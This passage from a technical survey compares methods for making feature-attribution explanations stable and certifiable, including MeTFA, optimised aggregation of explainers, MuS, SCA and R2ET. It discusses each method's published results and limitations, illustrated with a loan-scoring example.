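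The confidence level applies to each feature separately. A 224 × 224 image requires about 50,000 tests, so hundreds of pixels near the threshold could pass by chance. Gan and colleagues rejected the standard Bonferroni correction because it would need many more runs of the explainer. At the 5% level, the correction would require at least 20 noisy copies, and all 20 scores would have to fall on the same side of the threshold.

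### Which explainers MeTFA helps

Gan and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of a pixel's score over ten noisy versions of an image, averaged over all pixels and 100 images. The table gives the mean over three kinds of test noise: Gaussian, uniform and changes in brightness. MeTFA itself used ten noisy copies of each image, made with Gaussian noise. IGOS searches for a small region of the image that determines the prediction, and ScoreCAM combines maps of the network's internal activity.

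| Explainer | Network | Original | With MeTFA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | DenseNet-169 | 0.1163 | 0.0496 | 57% |
| LIME | ResNet-50 | 0.1773 | 0.0786 | 56% |
| Gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.0357 | 0.0157 | 56% |
| IGOS | ResNet-50 | 0.0318 | 0.0212 | 33% |
| ScoreCAM | ResNet-50 | 0.0395 | 0.0330 | 16% |

Each MeTFA map takes ten runs of the explainer. Averaging ten independent scores would cut pure sampling noise to 32% of its size, but MeTFA left RISE with 43% of its variation. A likely reason is that all ten copies share the noise in the test image, so averaging can't remove it.

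MeTFA with Gaussian noise made ScoreCAM less stable when only the brightness changed. ScoreCAM's variation rose from 0.0112 to 0.0201, because the noise disturbed the explanation more than the brightness change did. The gradient's variation on DenseNet-169 also rose, from 0.0140 to 0.0155, but it fell to 0.0095 when MeTFA used brightness noise instead. The user therefore has to guess which disturbances matter, although Gaussian noise was the best choice on average.

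Gan and colleagues suggest that ScoreCAM gains little because it doesn't sample and barely reacts to fragile features, and they cite its low original variation. But IGOS and the gradient had even lower variation on the same network and gained more. The variation measure also depends on the scale of the maps, as max-sensitivity does. The lack of sampling is a better explanation, but it can't be the whole one, since the gradient has no random step either.

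Most of the benefit comes from averaging rather than from the median. With 50 copies on ResNet-50, MeTFA reduced the gradient's variation to about 26% of its original size. It was about 10% more stable than SmoothGrad with the same copies, which implies that a plain mean would have reduced the variation to about 29%. The gap was somewhat larger for LEMNA, an explainer for recurrent networks, on toxic online comments with an average of half the words replaced by synonyms. A plain mean reduced LEMNA's variation from 0.153 to 0.067, and MeTFA reduced it to 0.055.

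A median works better than a mean only when extreme scores are common. For normally distributed scores, the median of a large sample has a variance about 57% higher than the mean's. MeTFA also uses a smaller share of the scores as $N$ grows, from seven of ten to 17 of 70. This may be why its advantage over SmoothGrad on noise-free test images shrank from 5.5% to 1.9% as the number of uniformly perturbed copies rose from 10 to 70.

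MeTFA's protection against attackers also varies by explainer. An attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that an explainer produces a map the attacker chose. For CAM, a relative of ScoreCAM, MeTFA tripled the average distance from the attacker's map, from 0.093 to 0.279. The distance rose only from 0.145 to 0.167 for MASK, which finds its map by optimisation. When the attacker also targeted MeTFA, CAM's distance fell to 0.171. These distances don't establish that MeTFA recovers the correct explanation, because a map can be far from the attacker's and still be wrong.

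Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA on gradient, sampling, optimisation and activation methods, but not on SHAP or Integrated Gradients. They also admit that MeTFA can only remove noise. If an explainer gives every feature the same score, MeTFA will too.

### Faithfulness on clean and noisy images

To test faithfulness, Gan and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. They used 1,000 images and the VGG16 network, and left out LIME because these tests can't score its all-or-nothing maps. They also introduced a noisy version of the test, which checks the clean image's map on ten noisy copies of the image.

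| Explainer | Clean, original | Clean, MeTFA | Noisy, original | Noisy, MeTFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.569 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.312 | 0.396 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.236 | 0.334 |

On clean images, MeTFA made RISE and ScoreCAM about 7% less faithful and IGOS 18% more faithful. In the noisy test, it improved all three. On text, it made LEMNA more faithful both with and without noise.

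Gan and colleagues think that the original RISE and ScoreCAM maps overfit fragile features, much as a classifier can score well on clean images and fail on noisy ones. The comparison is only partly apt, because an explanation is supposed to describe the model rather than generalise to new data. If the model relies on a fragile pattern in this image, a map that highlights the pattern is correct, and useful to a developer looking for such weaknesses. The drop could also have other causes, such as a loss of detail when MeTFA combines ten slightly different maps. One could test the idea by checking whether the pixels that only the original map ranks highly lose their influence on the model under noise, but the published experiments don't include that check.

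The noisy test also favours MeTFA by design, because MeTFA builds its map from noisy copies of the image and the test scores the map on noisy copies, while the original explainer uses only the clean image. In practice, a user with a noisy image would run the explainer on that image instead of reusing an old map. The test isn't circular, though, because it measures the model's responses and not agreement with MeTFA, and Gan and colleagues report gains even when the test noise differed from the noise MeTFA had used. These results are good evidence that MeTFA better describes the model's behaviour around the original image, but not at the image itself.

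The size of the gains is less certain. Under another noise setting, RISE's overall score rose from 0.378 to 0.846, but its insertion score was 1.30. Insertion divides the model's confidence in partly restored images by its confidence in the complete one, so a score above 1 means that the model was, on average, less confident in the complete noisy image than in the partly restored ones. Dividing by a low confidence can inflate the difference between two maps' scores. Gan and colleagues also label the two noise settings inconsistently. Even in the table above, RISE's improvement came entirely from insertion, while its deletion score worsened from 0.162 to 0.265.

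### Choosing weights across explainers

MeTFA can't correct an error that an explainer makes on every noisy copy, but another explainer may not make that error. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) combines $k$ explanations as $\sum_i\omega_i\Phi_i$, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and are chosen separately for each prediction.

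Let $r_i$ be the error of explainer $i$ on one random test. For infidelity, $r_i$ is the gap between the implied and the actual change in output. For sensitivity, it is the change in the attribution when the input moves slightly. The combined explanation's error is the weighted sum of the separate errors, so the best weights solve

$$\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\omega_i r_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i\omega_i=1.$$

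This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves to the global optimum. Adding the infidelity and sensitivity objectives gives another quadratic program, so one can optimise both together.

The central theorem follows from expanding the square. With $\bar r=\sum_i\omega_i r_i$,

$$\mathbb E\|\bar r\|^2=\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathbb E\|r_i\|^2-\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathbb E\|r_i-\bar r\|^2.$$

The combined explanation's error is lower than the weighted average error of the individual explainers by exactly the amount that their errors differ. If every explainer makes the same error, the last term is zero and combining them doesn't reduce the error.

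For the loan applicant, the attributions have to predict the effect of three changes: undoing the debt, the missed payments or both. Occlusion's attributions of −0.20 and −0.30 are exact for the single changes but off by 0.10 for the double one. SHAP's attributions of −0.15 and −0.25 are off by 0.05 for each single change and exact for the double one. If the three changes are equally likely, infidelity is 0.0033 for occlusion and 0.0017 for SHAP. The best combination puts a third of the weight on occlusion and two thirds on SHAP, which gives −0.167 and −0.267 and lowers infidelity to 0.0011. A plain average does nearly as well, at 0.00125.

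With exact optimal weights, the combination can't do worse than its best member, since all the weight could go to that member. In practice one estimates the weights from $m$ random tests. Decker and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$, the resulting loss in quality is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error any explainer can make. They combined seven explainers using 50 tests. For $\delta=0.05$, the square root is then 0.79, so the bound is at least 3.9 times the largest possible error and guarantees nothing. It would take more than 770 tests for the bound to fall below that maximum. The case for 50 tests therefore depends on the experiments.

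### How optimised weights performed

Decker and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on ImageNet photographs, each with seven explainers and five vision models. One measured average sensitivity, the mean change in the attribution under slight noise, and the other measured infidelity. Lower is better for both measures. They evaluated the weights on 200 new tests.

| Model | Measure | Best single explainer | Plain average | Optimised for this measure | Optimised for both |
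|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Sensitivity | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.456 |
| AlexNet | Sensitivity | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.364 |
| ResNet18 | Sensitivity | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| MobileNetV2 | Sensitivity | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.536 |
| MLPMixer | Sensitivity | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.483 |
| DenseNet121 | Infidelity | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.514 |
| ResNet18 | Infidelity | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.729 |
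| MobileNetV2 | Infidelity | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.467 |
| DeiT | Infidelity | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.339 |
| SwinT | Infidelity | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.341 |

Combinations with weights optimised for one measure beat the best single explainer by 15–32% on sensitivity and 7–13% on infidelity. A plain average did worse than the best single explainer in nine of the ten rows, so the way of combining the scores matters a lot here, unlike in MeTFA. Decker and colleagues chose the weights by blurring parts of the image, but on ResNet18 the combinations were still the most faithful when they replaced those parts with black or with the image's average colour.

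Optimising the weights for robustness or faithfulness alone can damage the other property. Weights chosen for robustness had higher infidelity than the best single explainer on four of the five models, and weights chosen for faithfulness were more sensitive than a plain average on four of the five. This happens because of the objective, since optimising for robustness alone would give all the weight to an explainer with constant scores. Optimising for both avoids this. It also beat the best single explainer in every row, so it is the sensible default.

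No fixed set of weights would have worked across images and models. The weight on a given explainer often ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 between images, and the explainers with the most weight differed between models. The sensitivity objective holds the weights constant while the input changes, so it doesn't measure instability caused by changes in the weights. A slightly different input would get newly optimised weights, which can alter the explanation even if every explainer's scores stay the same.

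The approach can also weight different settings of a single method. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, using two ways of dividing the image into patches and three strengths of the penalty that limits how many patches are selected. The optimiser put significantly more weight on the versions that select few patches when the object filled less than a fifth of the image than when it filled more than 60%. A penalty fixed in advance can't adapt to the image in this way. However, combining explainers is slower than using one, and Decker and colleagues warn that any weakness common to all the explainers will remain.

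### Averaging across models without LIME and SHAP

Some explainers may be too unstable to include in an average. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) left out LIME and SHAP, although other researchers have multiplied the two methods' scores together to resist deceptive models. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on each of five tabular data sets. They devised a new explainer for each of the first two models, used DeepLIFT for the network, scaled the three attributions to the same length and took the mean.

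Before choosing DeepLIFT, they compared it with LIME and SHAP on the same neural networks, using their 2024 robustness score. The score uses rank correlation to measure how consistent attributions are across realistic variants of an input. On Adult Income data, DeepLIFT scored 0.85, LIME 0.18 and SHAP 0.14. On a small cancer data set, the scores were 0.98, 0.56 and 0.17, in the same order. They concluded that LIME and SHAP would damage any ensemble. They don't report sample sizes for LIME or SHAP, so some of the gap may be noise that more queries would remove.

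Excluding an unstable explainer makes sense for a plain average. Suppose two explainers are right on average and make independent errors, with variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has a variance of 2.5, compared with 1 for the better explainer alone. The best weights, 0.9 and 0.1, give a variance of 0.9, which is only slightly better than leaving out the noisier explainer.

Even without LIME and SHAP, averaging didn't improve stability.

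| Data | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Average explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.611 | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.746 |
| Bank marketing | 0.523 | 0.735 | 0.787 | 0.658 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.710 | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.779 |
| Cancer | 0.833 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.849 |
| White wine | 0.696 | 0.666 | 0.930 | 0.667 |

On every data set, the averaged explanation scored below the mean score of the three explanations it combined. This is consistent with the theorem of Decker and colleagues, which covers squared errors, not rank correlations. When models disagree, averaging can bring the scores of several features close to zero, where a tiny change in the input reorders them. Vascotto and colleagues give the example of a feature with scores $\nu$, $\nu$ and $-2\nu$, which average to zero although every model uses the feature.

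They defend the average as a cautious explanation that draws on several models. They tested whether the robustness score could separate inputs on which the three models agreed from those on which they didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was between 0.50 and 0.61 on four data sets. It reached 0.92 on the cancer data, but the models disagreed on only four of those 50 cases. Like RoSHAP, the average partly describes models other than the one a lender has deployed.

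Users could make LIME more stable with MeTFA, S-LIME or GLIME before including it in an average. An aggregator could then use the stabilised explanations regardless of how they were stabilised.

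## Guarantees for any attribution method: multiplicative smoothing and stability certification

Averaging can make explanations steadier, but it doesn't prove how much change a particular explanation can withstand. MeTFA's confidence intervals come closest to doing so, but they apply only to the kind of noise the user chose. Two other methods can issue certificates for any explainer's output because they certify the model's prediction rather than the attribution. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) presents MuS, which replaces the model with a smoothed version and bounds how much that version's output can change. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA), which leaves the model unchanged and tests it on random samples.

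### What the certificates guarantee

Both systems reduce an attribution to a selection. They keep the highest-scoring features, typically the top quarter, and set the others to zero. Let the mask $\alpha$ have a one for each selected feature and a zero for each hidden one, and let $x\odot\alpha$ be the masked input. The explanation is hard-stable with radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features, in any combination, never changes the predicted class:

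$$\text{class of } f(x\odot\alpha') \;=\; \text{class of } f(x\odot\alpha)\quad\text{for all }\alpha'\ge\alpha\text{ with at most } r \text{ extra ones.}$$

Xue and colleagues show an explanation that fails this test. A Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, recognised a goldfish from only the quarter of the photograph that SHAP ranked highest. When the researchers revealed one more patch, the model predicted an axolotl.

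An explanation that selects only missed payments can pass. Suppose the lender refuses scores below 0.50, and the score is 0.40 with typical values for income and debt. Using the applicant's actual income instead gives 0.45, using the actual debt gives 0.20, and using both gives 0.25. The lender refuses the applicant in every case, so the explanation is stable at any radius.

The certificate holds the input constant and varies only how much of it the model receives, so it does not guarantee that the attribution will stay the same. If a slightly smaller debt led the explainer to select different features, the original certificate would remain valid and would not reveal the change. The certificate can also miss instability between runs. LIME might select only missed payments in one run and both debt and missed payments in the next, and both selections are stable at every radius.

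The certificate also does not establish faithfulness. Selecting income and missed payments also passes, although this applicant's income raised the score. As Xue and colleagues note, selecting every feature is always stable, so comparisons between explainers must hold the number of selected features constant.

Hard stability also compares masked inputs only with each other, so an attribution could be hard stable even if its selected features lead the model to the wrong class. Xue and colleagues therefore add a condition, consistency, which requires the selected features alone to produce the same class as the full input. Checking it takes one extra query.

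### How random masking produces a guarantee

The bounds of Lin and colleagues depend on how steep the model is, which is hard to calculate for a deep network. MuS avoids the calculation by building a model with a known limit. It feeds the original model $h$ many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the outputs:

$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\,h(x\odot s),\qquad \Pr(s_i=1)=\lambda.$$

Each feature stays with probability $\lambda$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means heavier smoothing. Now take two selections that differ in $d$ features. The original model receives different inputs only if the random mask keeps at least one of those $d$ features, which happens with probability at most $\lambda d$. Since every class probability lies between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than that:

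$$|f_k(x\odot\alpha)-f_k(x\odot\alpha')|\le\lambda d.$$

This makes $\lambda$ the smoothed model's Lipschitz constant, the most that one feature can change any class probability.

Revealing $r$ features can lower the leading class by $\lambda r$ and raise the runner-up by $\lambda r$. If their probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$ when the model receives only the selected features, the certified radius is

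$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

With a gap of 0.6 and $\lambda=1/8$, the radius is $0.6/0.25=2.4$, which certifies two features. The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. This limits MuS to certifying four features at $\lambda=1/8$, two at 1/4, one at 1/2 and none at any larger $\lambda$.

The proof doesn't require the mask to keep or drop features independently, which makes the method practical. An exact average over independent masks of 64 patches would take $2^{64}$ runs of the model. Xue and colleagues instead give each patch a fixed position on a circle, rotate the circle by a random amount, and keep the patches that land in an arc covering a fraction $\lambda$ of it. They allow only 64 rotations, so there are 64 masks, and at $\lambda=1/8$ each patch appears in eight of them. Running the model on all 64 gives the exact average, so the certificate holds with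 certainty.

Additive noise, the usual choice for smoothing a classifier, doesn't work here because it can reveal hidden features. If a hidden feature has the value 10, adding noise of 0.3 to its mask changes the mask from 0 to 0.3, and the model receives 3. But if the feature is first set to zero in the input and the noise is then added to a mask of ones, the model receives $0\times1.3=0$. Because the two procedures differ, a bound on changes to the mask wouldn't carry over to the masked input that the user wants to certify. Random masking multiplies instead of adding, so a hidden feature stays at zero in both procedures. In tests on 250 images, explanations also withstood every single-patch addition more often with random masking than with additive noise.

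### What MuS gives up

Xue and colleagues applied MuS to two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, and to RoBERTa, a language model that classified tweets. On the DebugML blog, they report that at $\lambda=1/8$ about 20% of 2,000 images had SHAP explanations that were consistent and certified for at least 1% of the image. They divided each image into 64 patches, each covering 1.6% of it, so unless they rounded the radii down, some of those certificates may not cover a single patch.

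The bound is also loose. At $\lambda=1/8$ the formula can certify at most four patches out of 64, but when Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, the radii they found often extended to as much as half the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no such addition exists, but the proof does assume the worst case, in which the output could swing from 0 to 1 whenever the random mask keeps an added patch.

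For such small radii, one could also check every combination on the original model. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 1,176 ways to reveal one or two of the other 48. Checking them all takes many more queries than MuS needs, but it gives an exact answer without smoothing. At a radius of four, there are about 213,000 combinations, which is too many to check for most uses.

Smoothing lowers accuracy because the model has to classify inputs with most of their features missing. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives the following figures for Vision Transformer on photographs and RoBERTa on tweets that each express one of four emotions.

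| $\lambda$ | Largest radius MuS can certify | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none | 0.893 | 0.834 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.727 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.663 | 0.398 |

At $\lambda=0.25$, RoBERTa classifies fewer than half of the tweets correctly, in return for a guarantee that covers at most two words. Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, probably because they fine-tuned a separate model on masked inputs for each value of $\lambda$, whereas the draft describes its classifiers as standard, without fine-tuning. Even with fine-tuning, ResNet50 lost a lot of accuracy. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a dissertation that covers both systems, Xue (2025) calls this trade-off the most significant limitation of MuS.

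The method therefore works with any model in theory, but a developer has to retrain the model to keep it accurate. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, so a lender would have to use that model to make its decisions, which takes 64 runs per applicant. If an auditor smoothed the lender's model from outside, the certificate would not cover the model the lender actually uses.

### Estimating how often the prediction survives

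SCA drops the requirement that no addition may change the prediction, and measures how often one does. Jin and colleagues define the stability rate as

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[\text{class of } f(x\odot\alpha')=\text{class of } f(x\odot\alpha)\big],$$

where $\alpha'$ is drawn uniformly from all selections that add up to $r$ features to $\alpha$. They call this property soft stability. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability. Estimating the rate takes three steps:

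1. Run the model on the selected features and record the class.
2. Draw $N$ random additions of up to $r$ features and run the model on each.
3. Calculate the share of runs, $\hat\tau_r$, that return the recorded class.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, $\hat\tau_r$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

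For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ this is $2.996/0.02=149.8$, so 150 samples are enough. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features or on the model. This is far fewer than the thousands of queries LIME may use to produce the explanation. However, reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 15,000 samples.

In an example from the earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, the prediction for a photograph of a cardoon stayed the same in 96.7% of 150 samples with up to four patches added to SHAP's selection. The true rate is therefore at least 86.7%, with 90% confidence. In Xue's example of a dog photograph, the rate for LIME's selection fell gradually, from 1.00 for up to two added patches to 0.92 for three, 0.86 for four and 0.81 for eight. Hard stability holds only up to two patches and would not measure the decline after that.

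### Why a high rate is not a worst-case guarantee

A sample of 150 can easily miss a rare exception. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147 hidden. Suppose exactly one of those 147 patches changes the prediction when revealed by itself. At a radius of one there are 148 possible selections, including the original, so the stability rate is 147/148, or 99.3%. The chance that 150 random draws all miss the bad patch is $(147/148)^{150}$, about 36%. In that case SCA would estimate the rate at 100%, although the explanation isn't hard-stable. Trying all 147 patches one by one would take slightly fewer queries and would always find the exception. Sampling becomes worthwhile at larger radii, because there are already 19 million combinations at a radius of four.

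Jin and colleagues also offer what they call a certificate for hard stability. If all $N$ samples keep the prediction and

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the additions would change it. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ this takes only 22 samples. But hard stability, by their own definition, allows no exceptions, and this certificate allows up to one in ten. With 150 unanimous samples the limit falls to 1.5%, which still leaves room for the bad patch above. They acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough where someone is actively looking for the exception.

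SCA draws uniformly from all combinations of hidden patches within the radius. With 147 hidden patches and a radius of 100, most combinations are of middling size, so the typical sample adds about 73 patches and hardly any add 100. A rate at radius 100 therefore describes what happens when about half of the hidden patches appear, and raising the radius to 147 barely changes it.

### How SCA compares with MuS

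To compare the two systems, Jin and colleagues converted MuS certificates into a rate, the share of inputs whose certified radius was at least $r$. They used 2,000 photographs and about 10,700 tweets. SCA usually gave higher rates than MuS, especially on images, and its rates were still informative at radii far beyond $1/(2\lambda)$, where MuS gives no guarantee. On RoBERTa, MuS was competitive at small radii, but only with $\lambda=1/8$, which smooths the model even more heavily than the settings in the table above.

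The two rates measure different things, however. If, for every image, 5% of the two-patch additions changed the prediction, the stability rate would be about 95%, but a perfect test of hard stability would certify no images. So part of SCA's lead comes from its weaker claim. Its more important advantage is that the claim applies to the model in use, at its full accuracy, and that an outsider with query access can check it.

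### Which explainers do best

Jin and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA (another gradient-based method) and a random selection, always with a quarter of the features. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four methods beat the random selection. On RoBERTa, the differences were much smaller. Hard certificates from MuS barely differed between the explainers. Xue and colleagues had earlier found with MuS that SHAP tended to need the fewest features for a certified explanation and the plain gradient the most, but many results were close and they didn't consider them decisive.

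Two selections that look alike can differ a lot in stability. In a DebugML example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches of a photograph, but with up to two patches added, LIME's stability rate was 0.37 and SHAP's was 0.76. Each estimate has an error of 0.1, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise.

This ranking nearly reverses the earlier results on input robustness, where LIME and SHAP did worse than gradient methods. Both results can hold because an explainer can select different features for two similar inputs and still find a sufficient set each time. The test probably also favors LIME and SHAP, because SCA queries the model with the same kind of masked inputs that removal-based explainers use.

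### Mild smoothing

SCA doesn't need a smoothed model, but Jin and colleagues found that light random masking, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, often raises the stability rate. ResNet50 and ResNet18 gained the most, and RoBERTa gained more than Vision Transformer. These tests used random selections of features, so they show how smoothing affects the model's behaviour but not how much it would help a real explanation. In the earlier draft, smoothing at $\lambda=0.5$ lowers accuracy by eight percentage points for Vision Transformer and eleven for RoBERTa. Jin and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy minor, though many users would disagree.

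To explain the gain, they write the model's output as a sum of terms, each of which appears only when a particular group of features is present. The loan formula already has this form. Random masking keeps a group of $k$ features together with probability $\lambda^k$, so it multiplies that group's term by $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda=0.6$, the loan score becomes

$$\tilde f=0.60+0.03a-0.06b-0.12c-0.036bc.$$

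The joint effect of debt and missed payments shrinks from 0.10 to 0.036, more than the separate effects do. Since smoothing multiplies every term by $\lambda$ or less, revealing features changes the output less. Jin and colleagues prove that if their method guarantees a stability rate of at least $1-Q/\gamma$ for the original model, it guarantees at least $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$ for the smoothed model. Here $Q$ measures the strength of the terms that new features can activate, and $\gamma$ is the distance between the output and the decision threshold.

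The theorem uses the same $\gamma$ for both models, but smoothing can move the output towards the threshold. For the loan applicant with only missed payments revealed, smoothing raises the score from 0.40 to 0.48, much closer to the lender's limit of 0.50. Revealing income then raises the smoothed score to 0.51, and the lender would approve the loan. One of the four possible additions (counting the empty one) changes the decision, so the stability rate at radius two falls from 1 to 0.75. This may be one reason the draft reports that the improvement isn't always steady as smoothing increases.

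### What the generality rests on

MuS and SCA work with any explainer because each certificate depends only on the selected features and the model. The explainer's scores, random samples and gradients don't matter once the features are selected, so even a handwritten list of features could receive a certificate. This helps auditors, who can compare LIME with Integrated Gradients on the same scale without knowing how either works.

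It also means that we can't infer the cause of a low rate from the rate alone. LIME's rate of 0.37 might come from too few perturbed samples, which S-LIME could correct, or from a kernel so narrow that GLIME would help. The selection might be too small, since the draft found higher rates for larger selections. Or the selection might be reasonable and the low rate due to the model. Transformers handle missing patches better than ResNet50, probably because their training includes random masking, so the same explainer can receive different rates on the two models. Jin and colleagues add that the rate depends on how features are hidden and on the cutoff for selecting them. They tested only square patches, with the top quarter selected.

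MuS does limit the attribution slightly in one case, when SHAP scores are computed with hidden features set to zero. If revealing a feature can't change the smoothed output by more than $\lambda$, then no SHAP score for that output can exceed $\lambda$ in magnitude, so changing the input can't move any score by more than $2\lambda$. But smoothing also shrinks the scores, so this limit doesn't show that they are more stable relative to their size.

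A certificate based on outputs can also miss differences inside the model. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that differ only in the weight they give to one feature, which is always zero in the test data. The models have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence on that data, but their outputs differ when the feature is nonzero. The theorem in the paper covers ordinary inputs, not the masked ones that MuS and SCA use. The example still applies to these systems because masking leaves a zero at zero, so both models would receive the same certificate for the same selection. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to weights, gradients or activations. That is true for a tester limited to ordinary data. A tester who can submit any input could set the feature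 to 1 and compare the outputs, though it would be hard to find the right feature among thousands.

### Certifying the attribution itself

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies the attributions of any black-box explainer, rather than the model's prediction, against small changes to an image. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and, in each copy, marks the highest-scoring pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It then certifies each pixel as important or unimportant, or leaves it uncertified. The result resembles MeTFA's three-way map, but the guarantee covers every input change up to a limited size, including any that an attacker chooses.

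The guarantee comes from a standard result on smoothing. If a pixel receives the same label with probability at least $p>1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the majority label can't change until the image has moved by a distance of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.25$, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.32. An attacker could use all of it on one colour value, or change each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by about 0.0008, less than a single brightness level in an ordinary image file.

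*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* compares 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers, so the approach is about as general as MuS. But it certifies the majority vote over noisy copies rather than the explainer's original map, much as MuS certifies the smoothed model rather than the original. It also discards the scores and runs the explainer many times, while SCA runs it once. Sarpong and Commey still list certified bounds on how much an attribution map can change as an open question. Certified labels partly answer this by limiting which pixels can enter or leave the important group, but they don't limit changes in the scores.

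Other researchers certify different properties with the same black-box approach. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues fix one explanation and look for the largest region around the input where it still meets a chosen standard of quality, such as fidelity, with high probability. A refused applicant could use this region to see how far the explanation applies to people in similar circumstances. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends black-box certification beyond feature attribution to algorithms that search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It runs any such algorithm on random subsets of the data and certifies how stable the results are.

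A method-specific certificate can guarantee more directly what an explanation contains. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) applies only to models that, like MuS, average their predictions over random subsets of the features, and it certifies only its own attributions, but it can guarantee that the reported features include ones that an attacker has altered. MuS and SCA could not provide this guarantee, because it depends on knowing how the explainer calculates its scores. On text, EnsembleSHAP's default settings use 10,000 subsets, each missing 80% of the words. The certified detection rate rises when the explanation reports more words and falls when the attacker may change more of them. Computing the attribution and the certificate adds less than half a second, presumably because the model has already run on all the subsets.

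## Training the model so that its explanations hold steady

A developer can retrain the classifier so that existing explainers give steadier results, instead of replacing it with a smoothed version as MuS does. Retraining is a general-purpose fix only if it also steadies the results of explainers that weren't used during training.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use a model with a single layer to show why training can help. The model is $f(x)=H(w^{\top}x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $H$ is the activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w^{\top}x)\,w$, which changes between two inputs by at most

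$$\max|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x-x'\|.$$

Weight decay lowers $\|w\|$, and a smoother activation function lowers $|H''|$. ReLU, the usual activation function, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1, so the formula gives no finite limit for it.

### How R2ET separates the top features

Users often see only the few highest-scoring features, and a small change in the scores can reorder them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore designed a training method, R2ET, that protects the top $k$ features. For a feature $i$ in the top $k$ and a feature $j$ outside it, let $h_{ij}(x)=\Phi_i(x)-\Phi_j(x)$ be the gap between their scores. The thickness of the pair is the average gap on the straight line from $x$ to a nearby input $x'$, averaged over random choices of $x'$:

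$$\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb E_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\right].$$

The ranking explanation thickness of the top $k$ is the mean of $\Theta_{ij}$ over all such pairs.

Maximising thickness directly would be slow. With ten nearby inputs and ten points on each line, every training example would need 200 backward passes, the computations that produce a network's gradients. Chen and colleagues instead use an approximate lower bound that depends only on $x$ and the radius $\epsilon$ of the neighbourhood:

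$$\Theta_{ij}\gtrsim h_{ij}(x)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big\|\nabla\Phi_i(x)-\nabla\Phi_j(x)\big\|.$$

In the loan model with continuous inputs, each feature's score is the absolute value of its slope. Missed payments score 0.30 and debt scores 0.20, a gap of 0.10. The gap shrinks fastest, by 0.141 per unit of distance, when debt falls while missed payments rise. Within a radius of 0.2, the thickness is at least 0.086. The input must move at least 0.71 before the two features can swap places.

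A wider gap and a lower curvature both raise the bound, so R2ET adds a term for each to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k<j}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\,\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|.$$

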